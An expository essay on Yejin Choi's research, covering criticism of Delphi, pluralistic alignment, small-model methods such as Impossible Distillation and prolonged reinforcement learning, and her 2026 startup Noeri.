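A month after the release, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that better data could not fix the project. They objected mainly to averaging people's moral judgments. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that when a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, the average guess was very close to the truth. This works because an ox has a weight that can be measured. Moral questions have no such check, and the majority may be prejudiced. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe.

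They also rejected the claim that Delphi only describes what people believe, arguing that a verdict such as "it's wrong" tells the reader how to act, whatever Delphi's makers intended. They added that societies change their moral views through dissent, as they did over slavery, but nobody can argue with a model or hold it responsible for its verdicts. The conference version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), extends the criticism to every model that passes moral judgment on short texts.

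Jiang and colleagues replied in a revision of their paper. They compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions around the world since 1981 without endorsing them. They answered the charge that conflicting judgments cannot add up to an ethics by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgments on particular cases and looking for the principles behind them. He later added that principles of justice must also correct the judgments, and philosophers now commonly work back and forth between judgments and principles. The judgments may conflict at the start, since the method is meant to reconcile them.

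The second reply is better, though it defends a method that Delphi only partly carries out, as the researchers acknowledge. For the journal version, they built a hybrid that combines Delphi's verdicts with ten written moral rules, such as "do not kill". Much like maieutic prompting, it uses a logic solver to find the most consistent set. The hybrid did somewhat better on hard cases taken from visitors' questions and slightly worse on ordinary ones.

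The comparison with a survey fails because Delphi gave only one answer. A survey can show that 60 percent of people think one thing and 40 percent another, but Delphi's output was just "it's wrong", which left out the minority view. Jiang and colleagues seem to have recognized the problem, because their open questions include whether machines could learn to give "distributional moral opinions" and whether users could adapt a model to particular value systems. Both ideas reappeared three years later as formal definitions.

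### How pluralism entered the talks

Value pluralism is the view that there are several real values, which can conflict and which no single measure captures. Choi gave a keynote in March 2022 at a symposium on measuring AI's competence in ethical reasoning, but her list of talks records only the event, not what she said. In December she told The New York Times (2022), "I'm excited about value pluralism, the fact that value is not singular."

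Her talk at Oxford's Ethics in AI Colloquium in June 2023 was about creativity and what generative AI means for artists, according to the abstract in OxTalks' *Ethics in AI Colloquium* (2023). The change is clearer in a talk that September, announced in NYU's *Can and Should Machines Learn Morality?* (2023). One of its questions was whether AI alignment might be at odds with value pluralism. Delphi had started from the worry that machines had no moral sense, but Choi was now asking whether the usual way of giving them one would favour some people's values over others'.

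The Delphi paper's open questions are a more direct source for this than her plea in Dublin to keep sentences on which people disagree. Her Dublin argument is similar to this one, because in both a majority vote throws away information about people, but the link between them is an inference.

### One question, three kinds of pluralism

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the idea. Taylor Sorensen was then Choi's doctoral student, and Choi is the last author. The paper defines three ways a model can be pluralistic, which are easiest to compare on a single question: is it all right to lie to protect a loved one's feelings?

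**Overton pluralism** is named after the Overton window, the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, and the model should present all of them. Here it might say that many people consider such a lie a kindness, others think it betrays trust, and others think it depends on what is at stake.

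**Steerable pluralism** means the model can answer faithfully from a perspective chosen by the user. For example, a model asked to reason as a strict Kantian should say that lying is wrong even when the truth hurts, while one asked to reason as a utilitarian should accept a lie that does more good than harm.

**Distributional pluralism** concerns many answers taken together. The model should give each answer as often as some chosen population does. If 60 percent of that population would say yes and 40 percent no, the model should say yes about six times in ten. One way to measure the error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of probabilities. A model that always gives the majority answer is off by

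(|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) / 2 = 0.4

while one that tosses a fair coin is off by only 0.1.

The first kind probably suits a person seeking advice, the second a novelist writing a character, and the third a researcher testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents. Each can also go wrong. Steering a model by nationality or religion risks stereotyping, and a model that matches a population's opinions will repeat the harmful ones as often as people in that population hold them.

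The Overton definition has the hardest problem, which is who decides what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree. They suggest finding the window by polling, with a minimum level of support, or by top-down filtering of bad answers. The objection that Talat and colleagues made to Delphi also applies to polling. A threshold of 10 percent would let in a prejudice that 40 percent of people share, and would have excluded many reformers when they were a small minority. Top-down filtering leaves the decision to whoever runs the filter. A window that is too wide also creates false balance by presenting a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one.

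Sorensen and colleagues propose that a model could state how much support each answer has, though they say current models do this badly. They also say that a pluralistic answer can be fairer without being neutral. I would not call that a solution, but a company whose model gives one answer has also decided which views to leave out, and its decision is harder to see.

### Models before and after alignment

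The paper's main empirical claim is that alignment training can make models worse at the distributional kind of pluralism. A little arithmetic shows why one might expect this. Suppose that 60 percent of the relevant training text says yes to a question and that the model says yes with probability q. Ordinary training on text minimises the average loss

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6, so the model learns the split. Now suppose that 60 percent of human raters prefer yes, and that training rewards the model each time a rater approves. The average reward is

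0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. A model that matches the population earns 0.52, and one that always says yes earns 0.6. In practice RLHF also penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, which weakens the effect.

Sorensen and colleagues tested several models before and after alignment on 741 survey questions about world affairs and morals, which both Americans and Japanese had answered, and on 120 items from a personality questionnaire. For each question, they averaged the probability the model assigned to each answer letter over five versions of the prompt. They then compared the resulting distribution with that of the human answers using Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match.

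| Distance from human answers | American opinions, before | After | Personality, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, then Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA, then Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
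| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The distance grew in every comparison except GPT-3's on personality, where the researchers could not confirm that the two versions were the same model before and after alignment. The distance between the Japanese and American answers was 0.26. Every model was further than that from the Americans even before alignment, and most ended up about twice that far.

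A check in the paper's appendix helps explain the change. The researchers shuffled each model's probabilities among the answers, which keeps them just as concentrated but removes any information about what people think. For Gemma, the gap between the original and aligned versions on American opinions was 0.16 both with and without shuffling. Shuffling also made little difference to the gap for the two LLaMA 2 models. So alignment seems to have worsened the match with people's opinions mostly by concentrating probability on one or two options, and much less by making the models favour unpopular ones. The original models, by contrast, spread their answers more widely than people do.

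The test is narrow because it uses multiple-choice questions and small models that are old by late 2026. Some of those models were also trained on example answers without any RLHF. In a guest lecture at Stanford, *Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen (2025) reported that later work also found that alignment often reduced distributional pluralism. But it increased Overton pluralism, because people on the internet rarely set out every side of a question and raters like answers that do. Results for steering were mixed. These findings are too varied to conclude that RLHF is bad for pluralism overall.

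### Safety and the need to choose

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed this literature in a short talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), and noted that it rarely addresses safety. Under the Roadmap, safety rules can narrow the set of reasonable answers and developers can forbid steering toward hate speech, but these limits are imposed on pluralism from outside. A model that deceives its users fails people of every political persuasion, and none of the three definitions would prevent this. The best reply is that the definitions address a separate problem, since someone would still have to decide whose wishes a perfectly obedient and honest model should follow.

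Kasirzadeh complained at more length that most of these projects have no grounding in theories of value pluralism. Developers choose what to count as a value, whom to ask, how to measure the answers and how to settle conflicts, but they seldom explain what makes those choices legitimate. She warned of "pluralistic washings". This criticism applies less to the Roadmap than to some of the other projects, because the Roadmap cites the philosophers and notes that many of them think values cannot be traded off at all, which would rule out one of its own proposed benchmarks. But it deliberately leaves open whom a model should be aligned to, which is the choice Kasirzadeh wants developers to justify.

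*From Talk to Triage: Pluralism is Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Alignment* raises another objection. It argues that the right values depend on the task and the user, and that researchers should judge what a system does as well as the values it expresses. One of its examples is medical triage. If doctors disagree about which of two patients to treat first, a system that lists the reasonable views leaves the choice unmade, and one that copies the doctors' disagreement in effect chooses by lottery.

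The Roadmap has a partial answer in what it calls a jury. Each member scores every option, and a formula combines the scores j₁ to jₙ:

w = [(j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 this is the ordinary average. As α grows, the lowest score counts for more, until only the least satisfied juror's score matters. Suppose three jurors give one option 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. The first option wins on the average, 6.3 to 5.7, but the second wins, 5 to 1, if only the lowest score counts. A jury can therefore decide without simply averaging, but somebody still has to choose its members and the value of α.

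### Toronto, February 2025, and after

By 2024 Choi regularly discussed pluralism in her talks. The word appeared in the titles of a talk she gave at the Simons Institute in Berkeley that September (Choi, 2024, *The Enigma of LLMs*) and an online seminar for the University of Toronto on 26 February 2025. The seminar's abstract (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *The enigma of LLMs*) opens with the idea that AI has become less intelligible to people as it has become more intelligent, and that "something deeply inhuman" remains in it. Choi promised to discuss how the creativity of language models compares with that of human writers, the obstacles and possible paths to pluralistic alignment, and the generative AI paradox. The suggested reading included the Roadmap, so this seminar is the talk most closely tied to it.

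Choi also received funding for a larger programme in 2024, when Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, made her a senior fellow of its AI2050 scheme. The project described in Schmidt Sciences' *Yejin Choi* covers theory, benchmarks and alignment methods for pluralism, a catalogue of human values called ValueGenome, and a process of reflection that people can inspect. At least the theoretical part addresses the gap Kasirzadeh pointed out.

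Two papers extended this work in late 2025, after the Toronto seminar. No title on Choi's list of talks refers to either. *Artificial Hivemind*, by Liwei Jiang, Choi and others, examined open-ended requests, which have many good answers. It found that a single model repeats itself and that models from different companies give similar answers. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers described time as a river. This also matters for steerable and Overton pluralism, because a user who is unhappy with one company's model may get much the same answer from its competitors.

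Sorensen's lecture gives a simple example of how this sameness arises. When asked for a random number, aligned models almost always pick 7. Human raters find 7 slightly more random than the other numbers, and a model trained to give the answer raters like best will pick it every time. A program can generate random numbers instead, but no such tool exists for stories or scientific hypotheses.

Modular Pluralism, one remedy Sorensen described, trains a separate model on text from each of several communities and consults them all for each question. It improved all three kinds of pluralism, though someone must first decide which communities get a model. Spectrum Tuning, the newer remedy, collects tasks on which human answers vary or the model has to match a distribution. It puts each task into a common format of description, inputs and outputs, and trains the model to predict only the outputs.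 Because the data contain the variation, the model learns to reproduce it, as in ordinary training on text. Sorensen reported that this brought models closer to human distributions, and that the tuned models were at least as good as the original models at picking up a perspective from examples in the prompt.

More variety can also mean more bad answers. Sorensen's example was a request for a haiku about a shark. A model that always returns the same haiku is reliable but without variety, while one that picks words at random gives highly varied answers that are almost never haikus.

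## Smaller models, better algorithms and who owns AI

Modular Pluralism gives every community its own model, which is practical only if good models are cheap to build. Choi has argued since 2021 that they can be. Her list of talks includes two from that year with David and Goliath in the title, one in May at a workshop on enormous language models and one in August at Stanford, on "the Art of Leaderboarding in the Era of Extreme-Scale Neural Models". Leaderboards are public rankings of test scores, and companies were then rising in these rankings with networks that no university could afford to train.

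Choi (2023) made the claim conditional in *Common Sense*, her abstract for AAMAS, writing that smaller academic models "can still have an edge" over industry's if they have help from knowledge or reasoning algorithms. She used the same abstract for VLDB three months later. Her titles grew bolder in 2025, with "Bending Scaling Laws with Brighter Algorithms" in March and September and "Democratizing Generative AI by Transcending Scaling Laws" in October. But Choi (2025) promised only to close the gap with larger models "in specific domains" in *The Art of Artificial Reasoning for Small Language Models*, a workshop abstract from that July.

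A scaling law usually has a form like

L = E + a / Cᵇ

where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computing power that went into training, and researchers fit the other three numbers to measurements. A better algorithm can lower a or raise b, so the same computers produce a better model. The difficulty for David is that Goliath can read the paper. Suppose a university has a thousandth of a company's computing power and finds a method that makes every operation count for ten. The university can now do what the company used to do with a hundredth of its machines. Once the company adopts the method, it is a thousand times ahead again. To gain ground, a small group needs a method that helps small models more than large ones, or a task on which size matters little.

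### Impossible Distillation

Choi's main example at CVPR in 2023 was shortening or rephrasing a single sentence, a task on which model size matters little. She introduced it with a recent exchange in which Rajan Anandan, an investor, asked how Indian startups could create large models for India, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI.

Her group had already used distillation, which means training a model on data that another model has generated, usually after filtering. With GPT-3 as the source, it had produced ATOMIC-10x, a machine-written successor to the ATOMIC collection that beat a human-written one on size, accuracy and variety. That still required GPT-3. For Impossible Distillation the researchers used GPT-2, OpenAI's much weaker model from 2019, and proceeded like this:

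1. GPT-2 generates a large pool of sentence pairs.
2. A second model judges whether one sentence follows from another. This entailment filter throws out a pair if the "summary" contains a claim that the longer sentence doesn't support. For paraphrases, each sentence must follow from the other.
3. Further filters remove summaries that are too long and pairs that add little variety.
4. The researchers train T5-large, a network with 770 million parameters, on the pairs that remain.
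5. The trained model generates a better set of pairs, and the researchers use these to train the final model.

The final dataset has 3.4 million pairs and a more varied vocabulary than Gigaword, a standard dataset of 4 million human-written pairs. Human raters scored summaries for fluency, faithfulness and conciseness, and gave an overall score. According to Choi's slides, the small model outperformed a GPT-3 model about 200 times its size.

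This can work because GPT-2 only has to be right occasionally. Suppose one pair in a hundred is good and the filters keep 90 percent of the good ones. If they also let through 1 percent of the bad ones, slightly less than half of the final dataset is good. If they let through 0.1 percent, about 90 percent of it is. The quality therefore comes mostly from the filters. These use entailment models, which usually learn from sentence pairs that people have labelled, such as those in SNLI, so the method still relied on human judgment even though nobody had to write summaries.

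The task also suits a small model unusually well. Summarizing a sentence requires no facts from outside it, and an automatic test can catch the worst errors, whereas diagnosing a patient has neither advantage. The experiment shows that a small specialized model can beat a large general one where an easy and reliable check exists, but such a model is still far from replacing GPT-3.

For planning, a harder task, the group went back to using a large model as a teacher. It trained its PlaSma models on plans that GPT-3.5 had written, including plans revised to fit a constraint, such as buying a video game online because the shop is too far away. A separate verifier scored each possible next step as the model wrote. The version with 11 billion parameters roughly matched GPT-3.5, which was 16 times larger, but depended on it for training data.

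### The Art of (Artificial) Reasoning

Choi gave the Posner Lecture at NeurIPS on 4 December 2025, according to the conference's announcement (NeurIPS, 2025). In her abstract for the lecture, *The Art of (Artificial) Reasoning*, she accepted that more data and computing power make stronger models. But she complained that the best models still had "jagged intelligence" and that the research literature was full of findings that seemed to contradict each other.

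The fullest written record of the talk is an attendee's notes, *Invited Talk*. Choi said brute-force scaling was ending because the supply of data was growing more slowly than computing power. Researchers could respond by getting more out of existing data, generating new data, or getting models to reason beyond their data. Much of the talk concerned reinforcement learning, the method behind the reasoning models that had dominated the year.

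In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. No human rates the answers, which is the main difference from RLHF. Choi's example was a model with 1.5 billion parameters that her colleagues at NVIDIA had trained unusually long, until it could compete with models of 7 billion.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report with Choi among its authors, explains the method. For each problem the model writes 16 answers. An answer with reward R gets the score

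A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the 16 rewards. If 4 answers are right and 12 wrong, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training shifts probability accordingly. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the researchers skip such problems.

Long training tends to fail because the model settles early on a few ways of answering, so its 16 attempts look alike and it stops learning. Researchers measure this as a fall in entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options. To counter this, the NVIDIA team capped how far one update could usefully move a word's probability at 40 percent for increases and 20 percent for decreases, which gives unlikely words more room to grow. The team also used a small penalty to keep the model close to a reference copy of itself, and replaced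 the reference with a recent version whenever progress stalled.

The training took eight separate runs, with repairs in between. After the third, for example, the model had started repeating itself without finishing, so the team began to penalise answers that didn't end properly. Accuracy rose by 14.7 points over the starting model on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The training used about 16,000 GPU hours, or three weeks on 32 NVIDIA H100 chips. It is a fair example of what Choi meant by effortful reinforcement learning. She told the NeurIPS audience that conclusions from the effortless kind do not carry over to it.

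However, the team began with a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, its large reasoning model. PlaSma's small models had also learned from a larger one.

### New abilities, or more reliable old ones

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) concluded from this work in *ProRL* that prolonged training can uncover "novel reasoning strategies". Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the same models in *The Invisible Leash* and got much less favorable results. Choi and three others co-wrote both papers.

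Wu and colleagues sampled hundreds or thousands of answers to each question before and after reinforcement learning, and recorded whether at least one was right. If a model has probability s of success on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the researchers sampled 2,048 answers, a question that the model gets right once in a thousand attempts would have an 87 percent chance of being solved at least once. Sampling that many answers separates questions the model almost never gets right in ordinary use from those it cannot solve.

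| Questions solved at least once | Before and after | Only after | Only before | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters (version 2) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

For every model, the questions it could no longer solve after training outnumbered those it had become able to solve. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the ProRL model was right 96 percent of the time on its first attempt, against 12 percent for the starting model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every question. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28 percent with one attempt, against 4 percent for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 percent and the starting model scored 40 percent.

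Someone who asks a question only once will want the trained model, since going from 12 to 96 percent is a large gain. The lost questions matter more in research, where a program can sometimes check thousands of attempts and one success is enough. But some of the losses may be less serious than they look. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the starting model solved 28 of 30 problems in 8,192 attempts and an earlier ProRL model solved 25. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guessing would almost certainly find the right one in that many attempts. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a model's final answers less varied, which would also reduce its lucky guesses.

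The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. On three kinds of puzzle, an early ProRL model stayed ahead however many attempts the researchers allowed, so training can add something. Across whole test sets, it mostly made existing abilities more reliable. One attendee, in *Thoughts on NeurIPS 2025* (2025), thought that Choi's talk conflicted with another paper at the conference, which had found that such training teaches models nothing new. The attendee also thought that she never quite addressed whether training extends what a model can do. They admitted to lacking expertise, but the objection is a good one, because the figures from Choi's own group support a claim about reliability much better than one about new reasoning.

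Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation of worked solutions, using the same starting model and the same problems. Imitation kept or widened the range of solvable questions on all six mathematics tests, while reinforcement learning narrowed it on four. On the Minerva test, reinforcement learning scored 41 percent with one attempt per question, compared with 36 percent for imitation, but with 256 attempts it scored 55 percent, compared with 67. This agrees with another example from the keynote, OpenThoughts, a project in which several universities and startups built an open dataset for small models to imitate. Choi said that with enough care over the data, imitation could compete with reinforcement learning.

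### Making data and making models think

Two more experiments in the keynote concerned the shortage of data. One moves reinforcement learning into the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. Before predicting the next word, the model writes a short thought. Its reward is the amount by which the thought helps:

reward = log p(next word | text and thought) − log p(next word | text)

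A thought that raises the probability of the correct word from 0.2 to 0.4 receives a reward of about 0.69, and one that doesn't change the probability receives zero. The text provides the answer, so the method doesn't need problems that a program can mark. Choi reported that the benefit persisted after later training and when the researchers matched the amount of computation.

In the other experiment, Prismatic Synthesis, a model generates both mathematics problems and their solutions, and the researchers keep a varied selection. To measure variety, they look at gradients, the changes that training on an example would make to a model's parameters. Two problems with different wording may push the parameters in the same direction, so the second teaches little. The TWIML AI Podcast's *The Evolution of Reasoning in Small Language Models with Yejin Choi* (2026) describes the method as filtering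 out overrepresented examples, and in the keynote Choi said that 70 to 90 percent of the generated data was discarded. The model that generated the data had 32 billion parameters. The models trained on the remaining data, without any human labels, beat others that had learned from teachers 20 times larger.

Prismatic Synthesis is the better argument for David because it needs neither a giant teacher model nor human labels. It improves on the idea in Impossible Distillation of generating far more data than needed and keeping the useful part. Like Impossible Distillation, it has a favourable subject, since mathematics problems have definite answers. Large companies could also use gradients to filter their own data.

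### Of humans, by humans, for humans

Choi closed the keynote with a case for democratizing AI. Another attendee's notes, *NeurIPS 2025*, record three demands: AI should reflect the values of the people it comes from, people around the world should develop and govern it, and it should serve all of them. The first demand returns to pluralistic alignment. At a smaller gathering that week, she described the alternative more sharply, warning that "we risk a future where AI serves AI, and humans serve AI", as Karutis reports in *Inside Laude Lounge @ NeurIPS 2025*.

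Small models don't meet these demands automatically. A handful of people can build a small model, and a large company can sell a useful service to almost everyone. Cheap models let more people afford to take part, but wider access also has risks, since it does nothing by itself to keep capable models from people who would misuse them. At the same gathering, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, also used David and Goliath to describe open science, but he feared disaster "either at the hands of bad people or at the hands of bad AI".

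Choi had taken the argument to the UN Security Council that September. *David, Goliath, and the future of AI*, a Stanford profile by Morrison that also appeals for donations, reports that she told the council the frontier narrows when only a few countries and companies can build the most powerful systems. Fewer researchers and institutions take part, and the world gets fewer unexpected discoveries. The argument appeals to self-interest as well as fairness, since even the leading countries would lose. It's hard to test because, although the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 came from one of those few companies, Anthropic, nobody can count the discoveries that excluded researchers would have made.

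Her public argument changed little in the following months. The January 2026 podcast covered the same experiments, and the Distinguished Lecture in Toronto on 16 April had the same title and abstract as the keynote, according to the University of Toronto's *The Art of (Artificial) Reasoning* (2026).

### Algorithms and compute in late 2026

Choi was right that progress in AI depends on more than brute force. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated.

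Yet Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and most experiments fail. A company with more chips can test more ideas, and test them on larger models, where they may behave differently. NVIDIA's prolonged training run used less than 6 × 10²² operations, even if its chips ran at full speed throughout. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 1,700 times larger. The strongest models of late 2026 still come from a few large companies, which have also adopted the better algorithms.

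The evidence supports the careful wording of Choi's abstracts more than it supports her titles. Small models can match large ones in specific domains, especially where a program can check the answers. Large models are still better in general, and better algorithms have not removed the advantage of owning the computing hardware.

### Noeri

On 16 November 2026 Choi and Carlos Guestrin, a Stanford colleague who directs the university's AI laboratory, launched Noeri, a company based on this thesis. Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*, reports that Menlo Ventures led the funding round and that NVIDIA, Cisco and Snowflake also invested. Noeri's software studies how a business works and proposes changes to its AI systems: new instructions, different tools, another model for one step of a task, or a model trained on the customer's own data. A person approves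 each change, and customers own the result.

In *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri's founders say they want many kinds of AI, built and owned by the people who know each problem best. They contrast this with "a single superintelligence, owned by a few", whose blind spots everyone would share. The name Noeri is their plural of a word for "intelligent". Jaehun Jung and Ximing Lu, who worked on Impossible Distillation, are among the founding staff.

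Wheatley (2026), in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*, traces the idea to a microbiology and immunology team at Stanford that wanted to spend less on OpenAI's models. Choi and Guestrin built a small model that learned how to use OpenAI's older models, and Choi says the combination beat GPT-5 on the team's projects. The example supports her view that a clever arrangement of models can replace a bigger one. But the system still depended on OpenAI's models, so the savings came from using them more skilfully. The comparison covers only one team's work, and GPT-5 was more than a year old when Noeri launched.

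Choi now has a financial interest in the claim that specialised systems can beat a central one, which she didn't have when she gave the David and Goliath talks. NVIDIA employed her, produced the prolonged-training results she presented at NeurIPS and has invested in her company, but its chips also train many of the giant models she criticises. In her keynote she asked for AI that belongs to everyone, while Noeri's plan would spread ownership first to businesses that can pay for it.
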